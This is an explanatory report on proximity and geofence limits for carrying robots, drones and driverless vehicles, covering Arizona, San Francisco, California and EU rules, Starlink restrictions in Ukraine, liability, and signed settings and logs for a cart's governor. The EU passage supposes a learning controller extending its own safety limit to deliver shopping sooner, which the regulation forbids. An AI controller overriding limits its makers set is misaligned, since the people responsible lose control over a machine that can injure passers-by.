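DJI could replace its no-fly zones with warnings because regulators had not required its drones to refuse a flight. Laws that tie a robot to a person or a place vary widely in what they require. Arizona's law describes how a carrying robot must be designed, San Francisco's requires a person to stay nearby, and California's lets officials order vehicles out of an area. None of the rules below requires a separate module that stops a ground robot when it gets too far from a person.

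| Rule | Who must comply | Limit | Automatic stop required? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, carrying robots | Maker and user | Designed to stay within 25 feet (7.6 m) of the owner | No, only brakes | Law since 2019 |
| San Francisco, delivery robots | Company testing the robot | Operator within 30 feet (9.1 m) | No | In the city's code |
| California, emergency orders | Vehicle manufacturer | Outside the emergency area | No, the company must direct its fleet | In force since 1 July 2026 |
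| California, deployment permits | Vehicle manufacturer | Inside the approved area | Yes, self-driving must not work elsewhere | Revised rules adopted in April 2026 |
| EU, machinery | Manufacturer | Inside the machine's "movement space" | The machine must stay inside, by whatever means | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU, most camera drones | Manufacturer and pilot | Mapped flight zones | No, a warning | In force |

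### Arizona's 25 feet

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2132* (2019) allowed small carrying robots on the state's pavements. It defines them as electrically powered machines that carry property, mainly on pavements and crossings. Each robot must have technology for carrying property under the "active monitoring" of a property owner, and be "primarily designed to remain within twenty-five feet" of that person. It must also weigh less than 80 pounds (36 kg) without its load, travel at no more than 12 mph (5.4 m/s) and have brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop.

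The 25-foot limit applies to the machine's design, so nobody breaks it if the shopping cart's owner runs for a bus and leaves the cart 50 m behind. A cart that occasionally overshoots may also qualify, because the definition includes the word "primarily". This wording suits what engineers can prove about a limit measured from a moving person. But the definition doesn't mention a distance sensor or an automatic stop, so a manufacturer could meet it without a governor, for instance by building a cart that follows its owner by camera and has ordinary brakes.

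A cart that fails the definition loses its permission to use the pavement, where Arizona generally bans vehicles, unless it qualifies as a delivery robot, a category the state had allowed a year earlier. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2132*, delivery robots must weigh less than 200 pounds (91 kg) and go no faster than 7 mph, and they can operate with or without a person's active control. The shopping cart's top speed is about 4.5 mph, so it could probably qualify if its maker equipped it to travel alone. It would then have no distance limit, but it would have to follow the operating rules for delivery robots. In practice, then, the 25-foot limit matters mainly for carts that go faster than 7 mph.

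At the highest legal speed, that limit is very hard to keep. A cart with the example's brakes and delay needs 11.2 m to react and stop from 12 mph, more than the 7.6 m limit. Brakes twice as strong would reduce this to 6.4 m. Subtracting that distance and the position error from the limit would leave a trigger distance of 0.9 m for a seated owner, so the cart could travel at full speed only right beside its owner.

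According to the fact sheet, anyone operating one of these carts has a driver's duties under the traffic and drink-driving laws, and faces the same penalties, except where a provision by its nature can't apply. It is somewhat unclear whether the drink-driving laws cover a drunk owner who walks home with the cart following. Neither document sets a penalty for exceeding 25 feet. The definition appears to remain in Arizona's traffic code, and Florida has a nearly identical category called a mobile carrier.

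### San Francisco's 30 feet

San Francisco bans commercial delivery robots from its pavements unless a company has a permit to test them, and a human operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot throughout the test. The company breaks this rule if the gap exceeds 30 feet, whether the robot or the operator caused it. A robot moving at the city's speed limit of 3 mph covers 30 feet in about seven seconds, so an operator who stops walking could quickly put the company in breach.

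A company could sensibly comply by giving the operator a radio tag and fitting the robot with a governor that stops it at a trigger distance, but the city doesn't require the robot itself to react. The company only has to explain in its application how to bring the robot to a complete stop. The distance rule also doesn't require the operator to watch the robot or hold a stop button.

The permit lasts 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions, and covers no more than three robots. The city can have only nine robots under permit at once. Testing is confined to certain industrial districts and to pavements that leave room for disabled people or have an effective width of six feet.

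A company that breaks the rules can face three kinds of financial penalty:

- a criminal fine of up to $100 for the first violation in a year, $200 for the second and $500 for each one after that
- a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, which the city has to seek in court
- an administrative penalty of up to $1,000 a day for each violation.

Losing the permit is probably the greater threat. The director of public works may revoke it if the company breaks a condition of approval, and must do so if the breach also creates a significant risk to public safety. A company whose permit is revoked can never get another unless it wins an appeal to the city's Board of Supervisors.

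Proving a breach could be difficult. Permit holders must send the city their test data every month, including any GPS data, along with reports of violations and complaints. But the robot's GPS track shows only where the robot went. To establish how far away the operator was, the city would need the company's own report, a photograph or a witness. Companies must let city staff watch at least one test session, but testing can last up to a year. A tag carried by the operator that logged its distance from the robot would provide the missing evidence, even if it never stopped the robot.

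These rules cover only devices that transport things for commercial purposes, so they probably don't apply to the shopping cart when its owner uses it to carry their own groceries. A supermarket that lent carts to its customers would find it harder to argue that the rules don't apply. The rules are still in the city's published code.

### Orders to leave an emergency

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California, including police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers, have been able to order a manufacturer's driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area by sending the manufacturer an emergency geofencing message. The message can be as simple as a street address or an intersection. Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, the manufacturer then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet". The official must state how long the order will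 last and can extend it.

The statute gives the company two minutes to issue its instruction but sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave. A car travelling at 30 mph covers a mile in that time. A two-minute delay is reasonable for closing streets around a fire, but far too long for stopping a vehicle that is already driving towards a fire hose.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes a stricter duty in its press release of 28 April, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which states that vehicles already in the area must leave and no others may enter. If vehicles violate this, the DMV may restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit, depending on the circumstances. The regulation itself, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeats the two-minute duty and adds that the area must remain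 in place for as long as the official specifies. A company that misses the two-minute deadline has clearly broken the rule, but it is less clear whether a company is in breach if it sends the instruction on time and one car stays behind. The DMV could still act against that company, because it can restrict or suspend a permit when vehicles pose an unreasonable risk.

The official sends the order to the company, which relays it to the cars, with no automatic cut-off. The order can take effect through the same software that plans the cars' ordinary routes. An earlier draft of the bill, on LegiScan, would have required manufacturers to certify that the vehicle itself could comply with geofencing protocols. Under the current rule, a car that has lost its connection might not receive the order, though manufacturers of driverless cars must keep a backup communications network and explain to the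 department what the vehicle will do if the link fails.

California's law also covers vehicles that get in the way of emergency officials. A manufacturer must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it as directed or let an official move it. Police in Arizona needed something similar when DoorDash's robot stopped in the middle of their operation. But California's duties apply to manufacturers of autonomous vehicles that use public roads, so they wouldn't cover a shopping cart on a pavement.

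### Vehicles that can't drive themselves elsewhere

The same California regulation contains a stronger limit that has attracted less attention. To get a permit for commercial use, a manufacturer must identify the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions where it can drive itself, and certify that the vehicle is designed to be incapable of operating autonomously outside that domain. If the approved domain is part of San Francisco, for example, the vehicle must enforce a keep-in limit with a fixed boundary.

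The manufacturer also has to describe the fallback. The regulation's examples include handing over to a driver, moving out of the traffic lanes, and continuing to a place where the vehicle can make a controlled stop.

To expand the area, the manufacturer must apply to the department, pay $3,275 and wait for approval before using the vehicles in the added area. The department can shrink the area as a penalty, cut the size of the fleet or its operating hours, or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it can act immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard or the manufacturer has misrepresented their safety.

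This is much closer to a governor than an emergency order is. But the regulation does not require the boundary check to have its own processor or positioning system, so a manufacturer could build it into the driving software. The department reviews the company's safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, and may consult outside experts. The strength of the limit will depend partly on how closely they examine the check's independence.

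### The EU's "movement space"

From 20 January 2027, anyone who makes machines for sale in the EU must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. A 2006 directive applies until then, and products already on the market under it can stay on sale. A self-driving shopping cart would probably count as machinery.

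Annex III of the Regulation (consolidated text of 29 May 2026) sets health and safety requirements, including one for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space".

Annex III obliges the manufacturer to enforce a boundary but gives no size for this space and leaves the choice of boundary largely to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to determine the machine's limits in a risk assessment and describe its intended travel and working areas in the instructions. The wording doesn't require the space to stay in one place, so a circle of 7.6 m around a walking owner would seem to qualify. An area covering every pavement in Paris might also qualify if the manufacturer could show that the cart was safe on all of them.

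It also leaves open how the machine stays inside. Annex III doesn't mention a separate governor or a relay in the motors' power line, but it does require that faults in the control system's hardware or logic don't lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer whose only safeguard was an instruction in a language model's prompt would find this very hard to show. With an independent governor, the manufacturer could offer a small module and a proof as evidence.

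The biggest uncertainty is which robots the rule covers, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A cart that keeps learning from its journeys surely counts, but a robot whose neural network was trained in the factory and hasn't changed since is a harder case. On a narrow reading it isn't evolving, so the movement-space rule wouldn't cover many of the robots whose behavior is hardest to predict.

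A second rule applies to all machines, whether or not they learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. Annex III specifically includes the machine's learning phase. So even if the cart's controller learned that a 15 m limit would get the shopping delivered sooner, it couldn't extend its limit to that distance. Nor could the owner, if the longer limit was dangerous. Presumably both could shorten it.

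The Regulation also requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their safety-critical software, legitimate or not. Their logs of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years. Self-evolving machines must also keep data for a year on the decisions made by their software-based safety systems. After an accident, an inspector could use these records to find out whether someone had altered the limit.

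A governor that itself learns will cost more to fit, because an independent body must assess safety components with self-evolving behavior before sale, including such systems when the manufacturer builds them into a machine. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep the governor simple.

### A supervisor at any distance

Annex III requires a supervisory function, "where relevant", for mobile machines that work without an operator's constant attention. This is a device through which a person, the supervisor, receives information and alerts from the machine and can order it only to stop, start, or move to a safe position. The supervisor may give these orders only when they can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function isn't active.

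This ties the machine to a person without setting a distance. A supervisor 100 km away with good cameras could comply, while an owner 5 m away might not if their phone was the supervisory device and had stopped working. One purpose of a proximity limit is to keep someone responsible in touch with the machine, and the European Union addresses it by regulating what that person can see and do. However, the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, and a distant supervisor can't pull a child out from under the machine.

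The clearest automatic cut-off in the Regulation applies to remote-controlled machines. They must stop immediately if the driver loses control, if they receive a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no "validation signal" (a heartbeat) arrives within a specified time. Because radio signals fade with distance, the validation requirement also acts as a rough distance limit, but the range could be hundreds of metres, and Annex III doesn't specify how long the machine may wait for the signal.

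An autonomous machine must instead either work in an enclosed zone with guards or sensors around the edge, or carry sensors that detect people, animals and obstacles nearby. It must have both if the risk assessment calls for them. Nobody can fence off a public pavement for a shopping cart, so in practice the cart will need to carry sensors. These address the harm it could do inside its 7.6 m circle.

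How a manufacturer classifies the cart could matter a good deal. The Regulation has a separate category for machines controlled by someone on foot, such as powered pallet trucks, which may move only while the person keeps operating a control. If authorities put the cart in this category, its owner would have to hold down a button throughout the trip, which would defeat the purpose of a cart that follows by itself.

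A manufacturer breaches the Regulation by selling a machine that doesn't meet the requirements, even if the machine has never left its movement space. Authorities can have such products withdrawn from sale or recalled from customers. Member states set the penalties, so a fine could differ between France and Poland. The provision on penalties applies from 20 October 2026, three months before the main rules.

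The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, makes the Machinery Regulation the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. It leaves the wording of the regulation's Annex III unchanged but requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI that must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, points out in its explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A manufacturer designing a cart today therefore knows the rule on movement space but not all the tests a learned safety system will have to pass.

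### Warnings and cages for drones

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 sorts new drones into classes and requires a function called geo-awareness in classes C1 to C3, which include most camera drones heavier than 250 g. The drone must be able to load a map of restricted zones and warn the pilot when it is about to breach one or when its position is too uncertain for the function to work. It doesn't have to stop, so DJI could remove its locked zones in Europe and still comply.

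A manufacturer may add a function that keeps the drone out of a zone, but the function must not endanger the flight and must alert the pilot when it blocks the drone. Those conditions might have helped the pilot in Georgia whose drone hovered at an invisible boundary until he grabbed it. The pilot or the drone's operator remains responsible for obeying the zones and keeping the map up to date. National law sets the penalties for flying into a zone.

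Class C6 is much stricter. It covers drones for certain flights beyond the pilot's sight, over ground that the operator controls. The drone must have a function that keeps it inside a volume the operator has programmed, and the pilot must keep this function active during the flight. The pilot must also have a way to end the flight that works independently of the autopilot and the boundary function, and that forces the drone down without letting it fly on sideways. These requirements come closer to mandating a governor than any of the ground-robot rules do. However, a person must trigger the independent system, whereas NASA's Safeguard ends the flight automatically.

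### Autonomous weapons

Some military rules also limit where a machine may act. The January 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a period and a geographic area that match the intentions of their commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. The directive sets no maximum area. It is internal policy that binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it. At the UN, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been drafting elements of a possible international agreement, including limits on how long and over what area such weapons may operate. Their mandate runs to the convention's review conference in November 2026, which has not yet taken place. The convention's members decide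 by consensus, so a single country can block a binding limit.

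## Who may set or lift the limit, and who answers when it fails?

A governor enforces whatever limit people set. The EU's Machinery Regulation leaves the size of a machine's movement space largely to the manufacturer, while California lets a police officer close an area to driverless vehicles. For the shopping cart, someone has to decide how long the limit is, who may change it, who may override it in an emergency, who may disable the cart remotely, and who may read its logs.

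The powers to set and lift the limit could go to the manufacturer, the owner, a public authority such as the city, or the person carrying the tag, who isn't always the owner. A supermarket might lend a cart to a shopper, or a daughter might buy one for her father.

| Holder | What they know | What they gain | How they could abuse the power | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Braking, delay and faults across the fleet | Fewer accidents, and possibly repair income | Disabling carts repaired elsewhere | Bankruptcy, or theft of its digital keys |
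| Owner | The route, the load and the reason for a longer distance | Convenience | Raising the limit and leaving the cart unattended | A stolen phone |
| Public authority | Local hazards, such as a fire | Clear streets | Stopping the carts of people at a protest | A network failure |
| Person with the tag | Where they are and whether they can supervise | Control over a machine beside them | Walking off so that nobody else can use the cart | A lost tag or a flat battery |

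Only the manufacturer is likely to know which limits the cart can keep. If an owner shortened the limit from 7.6 m to 2 m, the cart couldn't keep it at full speed, because reacting, braking and position error take up 2.23 m even when the owner is seated. The governor would also have to lower the top speed. The cart can brake in time to keep a 15 m limit, but the owner would then be farther away if it hit a pedestrian, and pedestrians have no say in the setting.

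It therefore makes sense for the manufacturer to fix the range of distances the cart can keep, for the city to set a maximum for its pavements, and for the owner to choose a distance that satisfies both. The person carrying the tag should always be able to stop the cart, whoever owns it.

### Satellite internet in Ukraine

The power to shorten a limit needs guarding as well as the power to raise one, because a sudden restriction can also do harm, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Ukrainian forces use SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, to communicate and to control drones. SpaceX can cut the service off in a chosen area or above a chosen speed.

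ARISE News' *Reuters: Musk Ordered Starlink Shutdown As Ukraine Advanced In Counteroffensive Against Russia* summarizes a Reuters investigation into one such restriction. According to three people familiar with the matter, Elon Musk told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to disable Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle a Russian position failed. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error.

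In early 2026 SpaceX restricted the service again, this time with the Ukrainian government, because Russia was mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones. DroneXL (2026) reports that SpaceX began disconnecting terminals that moved faster than about 75 to 90 km/h, though Ukrainian brigades could have the limit removed from registered terminals. A whitelist then blocked every unapproved terminal. In *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been 'cut off'*, Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) quote a Ukrainian officer whose two combat positions also lost communication. The restriction cut off some of the people it was meant to protect, even though there was a published way to get an exemption.

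On 14 October 2026, drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection at high speed. Ukrainian forces had received no warning, and missions failed, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Accounts of who ordered the restriction conflict:

- Two U.S. officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, in a report carried by The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior U.S. official said the president had made no such request.
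- U.S. officials and others told *The Wall Street Journal* that Musk gave the order, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk holds a switch over the war in Ukraine*.
- Musk wrote that limits on Starshield "are decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS", meaning the president.
- Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the Pentagon hadn't withdrawn anything and that Starlink sets its own terms of service.

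The limit's value was also unclear. A person in Ukraine's defence ministry said on 15 October that the terminals were working again at up to 160 km/h. Four days later, President Zelensky reported failures at speeds between 130 and 161 km/h, according to Censor.NET's *Musk personally ordered restriction on Starlink operations in Ukraine*. Drone crews therefore had to plan missions without knowing the limit's exact value, who had set it or when it would end.

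Starlink restricts a drone's connection but doesn't stop the drone itself, so what the drone does next depends on the fallback its maker built in. The case is still relevant to a cart whose limit the manufacturer can change remotely. If the manufacturer shortened the limit overnight, the cart would stop in places where its owner had never seen it stop.

### Trains in the wrong workshop

A company can also use a location limit to protect its business. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reports that Newag, a Polish train maker, put code in its Impuls trains that stopped them from running if a GPS tracker showed they had spent a certain number of days in an independent repair company's workshop. Newag denies disabling the trains.

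The dispute over Newag trains began in 2022, when an operator in Lower Silesia reported that four of its trains wouldn't start. An independent workshop, SPS, found unexplained software problems, and a hacker group called Dragon Sector became involved in the repairs. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag later sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. The dispute involves 11 trains, according to Railway Technology.

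Newag also demanded that the operator take the repaired trains out of service, saying that hackers had altered them and they might be unsafe. 404 Media says the company couldn't substantiate this. The maker of a governor could make the same argument more convincingly, because outsiders shouldn't alter a safety module. But that doesn't justify blocking every repair. An independent workshop should be able to replace a wheel or a battery and then run the governor's self-test without asking the manufacturer.

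### Disabling a robot remotely

There are good reasons to let someone disable a cart remotely. A thief may have taken it, or the manufacturer may have discovered that a batch of brakes is failing. In both cases the cart may be working normally when the order arrives. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes this withdrawal of authority from a fault and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised.

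An immediate stop is usually the wrong response. If 10,000 carts each run for two hours a day, about 830 are in use at any moment, on average. If 5% of those are crossing a road, an order that stops the whole fleet at once will leave about 40 carts in traffic. It would be better for the order to take effect the next time each cart starts, with a message telling the owner the reason for the order and who issued it. If the brakes are failing, the manufacturer could also lower the top speed immediately.

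Anyone who needs to stop a cart urgently is probably standing near it, so an emergency control belongs on the cart. A police officer would need only a brake release and a slow-drive button. Giving every officer a digital master key would be riskier, since one stolen copy could open every cart in the city.

### Keeping the owner's position private

The governor needs only the distance to the owner, not the owner's location. With radio ranging, it can overwrite each distance with the next reading a tenth of a second later, and no data has to leave the cart. Other people's receivers could still recognise a tag that always transmits the same identifier, so the tag should change its identifier often, in a sequence that only the cart can predict.

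With cloud tracking, the owner's phone and the cart send their positions to a company's server, which calculates the distance. At one report a second, a two-hour trip produces 7,200 positions for the owner, and a year of daily trips produces more than 2.6 million. These records would reveal where the owner lives, worships and sees a doctor. Cloud tracking is also worse for safety, because half a second of network delay at full speed means the governor has to trigger another metre earlier.

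A company that restricts devices by location over a network generally has to know where they are. In Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, an engineer who built internet infrastructure in the United States says SpaceX knows exactly where the Starlink terminals are. According to The Record, Ukraine reduced one privacy risk of its whitelist of terminals by giving military units a separate registration channel that didn't require their account details.

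An anti-theft tracker in a cart that stays within 7.6 m of a person also tracks that person, even if it reports only the cart's position. An abusive partner who controlled the account could use it to follow someone, and an employer could use it to follow staff who work with the carts. The person carrying the tag should therefore be able to see who has access to the cart's position and switch that access off. Even then, the cart could still send its position after being stranded for several minutes.

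Investigators need some data after an accident, but rarely a map of the whole journey. The governor could record distance and speed ten times a second, keep the last 30 seconds of readings, and save them only when it acts. These readings would show whether the governor braked in time without showing where the owner had been that day.

### Should the law require a limit?

A city could require every carrying robot on its pavements to have a governor that stops the robot at a set distance from its owner. The main argument is that the governor works however the owner behaves. A fine deters only people who know the rule and expect to be caught, and it comes after the injury. Buyers may also be unwilling to pay for a part that mostly protects strangers, so a manufacturer that fits one voluntarily would be at a disadvantage.

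A required limit doesn't remove the operator's responsibility. The person at the helm of a boat with a compulsory cut-off switch still has to steer safely. Opponents still argue against required limits on the grounds that the operator should be responsible. According to Moore, DJI used this argument when it replaced its no-fly zones with warnings, writing that the change "gives back control to operators".

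A mandatory limit will also block some legitimate uses. An owner with a bad knee, for example, may want to send the cart ahead to the front door. DJI's unlocking system delayed emergency services. The city could approve common uses in advance so that the cart can lift the limit automatically, but the limit would still block uses that nobody foresaw, especially at night when no official is available to approve them.

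False confidence is harder to deal with. In an invented example, carts in a country without limits injure 100 people a year, 20 of them more than 7.6 m from the owner and 80 closer. A perfect limit would prevent the 20 distant injuries, but if owners then paid less attention and the closer injuries rose by 25%, to 100, the total would not change. Before requiring a limit, a city should therefore find out how much of the harm happens far from the owner, and how much less carefully people supervise a cart that stops by itself. A small trial could compare carts with and without governors.

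Opponents also warn that a central switch would attract attackers, because whoever controlled it could stop every cart or lift every limit. This is a good argument against requiring remote control, which a proximity limit doesn't need. A motorboat's kill cord, for example, has no network connection to attack. A limit based on a map of restricted areas is more exposed to attack because someone has to keep sending it updates.

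There is therefore a stronger case for requiring a local limit around a person than for requiring mapped zones, and a stronger case for regulating a heavy or fast robot this way than a small cart. A 159 kg delivery robot that has lost contact with its operator can seriously injure someone before anyone reaches it.

### Who pays when someone is hurt

The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay when a defective product injures someone or damages private property, even if they took every care. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). A 1985 directive continues to cover products already on the market by then.

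A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must also consider whether it failed to do so. A governor fits this description. Software counts as a product, so the company that wrote the controller can be liable as a manufacturer. If that company designed the controller to keep learning, it remains liable when the controller develops unexpected behavior that causes harm.

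The table shows how liability might be divided if the cart injures a passer-by, assuming the cart's manufacturer bought the controller and the governor from other companies.

| What went wrong | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| The governor's relay welded shut | Cart maker and governor maker |
| The cart maker specified a governor design that assumed better brakes than the cart has | Cart maker, while the governor maker has a defence |
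| A software update made the cart faster but left the trigger distance unchanged | Cart maker, and the controller maker if its update was defective |
| A thief used a security flaw in the governor | Cart maker and governor maker, with no reduction for the thief's part |
| A rental company raised the limit to 50 m and hired the carts out | Rental company, as a manufacturer, if the change was substantial |
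| A private owner wired round the relay | Owner, under national law, and the makers too if the product was already defective |

When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. A passer-by with losses of €60,000 could sue the cart maker alone, which would pay and then try to recover a share from the others. If the cart maker waived that right in its contract with a small software company, it may be unable to recover anything from that company.

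The rule on altered products treats a person who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer only if they then supply it or put it into service commercially. A private owner who bypasses the governor on their own cart doesn't seem to meet that condition, so anyone the cart harms would have to rely on national law, such as the rules on negligence. An owner without insurance might be unable to pay damages.

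A court must take reasonably foreseeable use into account, including some misuse, even if the cart maker argues that the product was safe when sold. Owners will predictably drop the tag into the basket, so a cart that can't detect this may well be defective. A cart is probably not defective if its owner has cut open a sealed case and soldered a wire across the relay. If a defect and the owner's alteration together injure a passer-by, the maker still owes the passer-by full compensation. If the owner is injured instead, the court may reduce or refuse compensation.

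Remote control also affects liability. As long as the manufacturer can supply updates, the product is legally within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale. It can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, though not if the owner received the update and didn't install it. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law-firm commentary, advises companies to plan their updates with these rules in mind. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability in a contract with the customer. A cart that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection could also be defective, which is another reason to keep the governor on board.

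A badly written mandate could leave victims worse off, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. If a law required the cart to stop immediately at 7.6 m and it stopped on a railway crossing, the manufacturer could use this defence. The defence would be much harder to use if the law required the cart to stay within the limit but let the manufacturer choose the fallback.

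Good logs can determine the outcome of these cases. Once the victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The same presumption applies if the cart lacks a legally required log, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The directive doesn't provide compensation for an invasion of privacy alone, so an owner whose movements were leaked would have to use data-protection law.

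### Settings that no one can quietly change

A signed setting lets the governor check who authorised a change without trusting the phone or network that delivered it. The issuer signs the message with a secret key. The governor holds a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. The message should contain the cart's serial number, the new limit, its duration, and a counter that goes up with each message. The serial number prevents someone from using the message on another cart, and the counter prevents them from recording Monday's permission for 50 m and using it again on Friday.

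An owner could lower the limit alone if the cart can keep the new distance. Raising it beyond the city's maximum could require signatures from both the city and the manufacturer. If each has a 1% chance of losing control of its key in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that both lose control that year is one in 10,000. Most of this benefit disappears if both store their keys with the same cloud company. Collecting two signatures takes time, so the slow-drive button should work without them.

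Permission to exceed the usual limit should expire. An owner might be allowed 50 m for 20 minutes, counted down by the governor's own timer so that nobody can extend the period by changing the cart's clock. When the time runs out, the limit returns to 7.6 m and a cart still 30 m away has to stop, so the governor should warn the owner a few minutes earlier. Remote restrictions could also expire, for example after 30 days unless the issuer renews them and states a reason. But a restriction for dangerous brakes should last until a technician has repaired them.

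A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The governor gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint = hash(this entry + previous fingerprint)

The hash's result changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes, so altering one entry makes every later fingerprint wrong. Someone with full control of the governor could recalculate them all, so the cart should send its latest fingerprint to the owner's phone and an insurer every day. The fingerprint doesn't reveal where the cart has been. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal of authority reaches the machine, who approved the response, and what authority existed throughout. In the Starshield dispute, a log of this kind could have shown whose key changed the speed limit, but not who had told the keyholder to change it.

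Independent testers can check whether the limit holds by buying carts from ordinary shops and trying to make them exceed it. Driving tests probably won't reveal a hidden rule like the one 404 Media describes, which stopped trains from running normally only after they had spent time in an independent workshop. Testers therefore also need to read the governor's code, which is short enough to make this realistic. The governor could then refuse any software that the manufacturer and the testing laboratory haven't both signed. The laboratory would need a deadline for urgent reviews, because every cart remains vulnerable until it approves a security fix.
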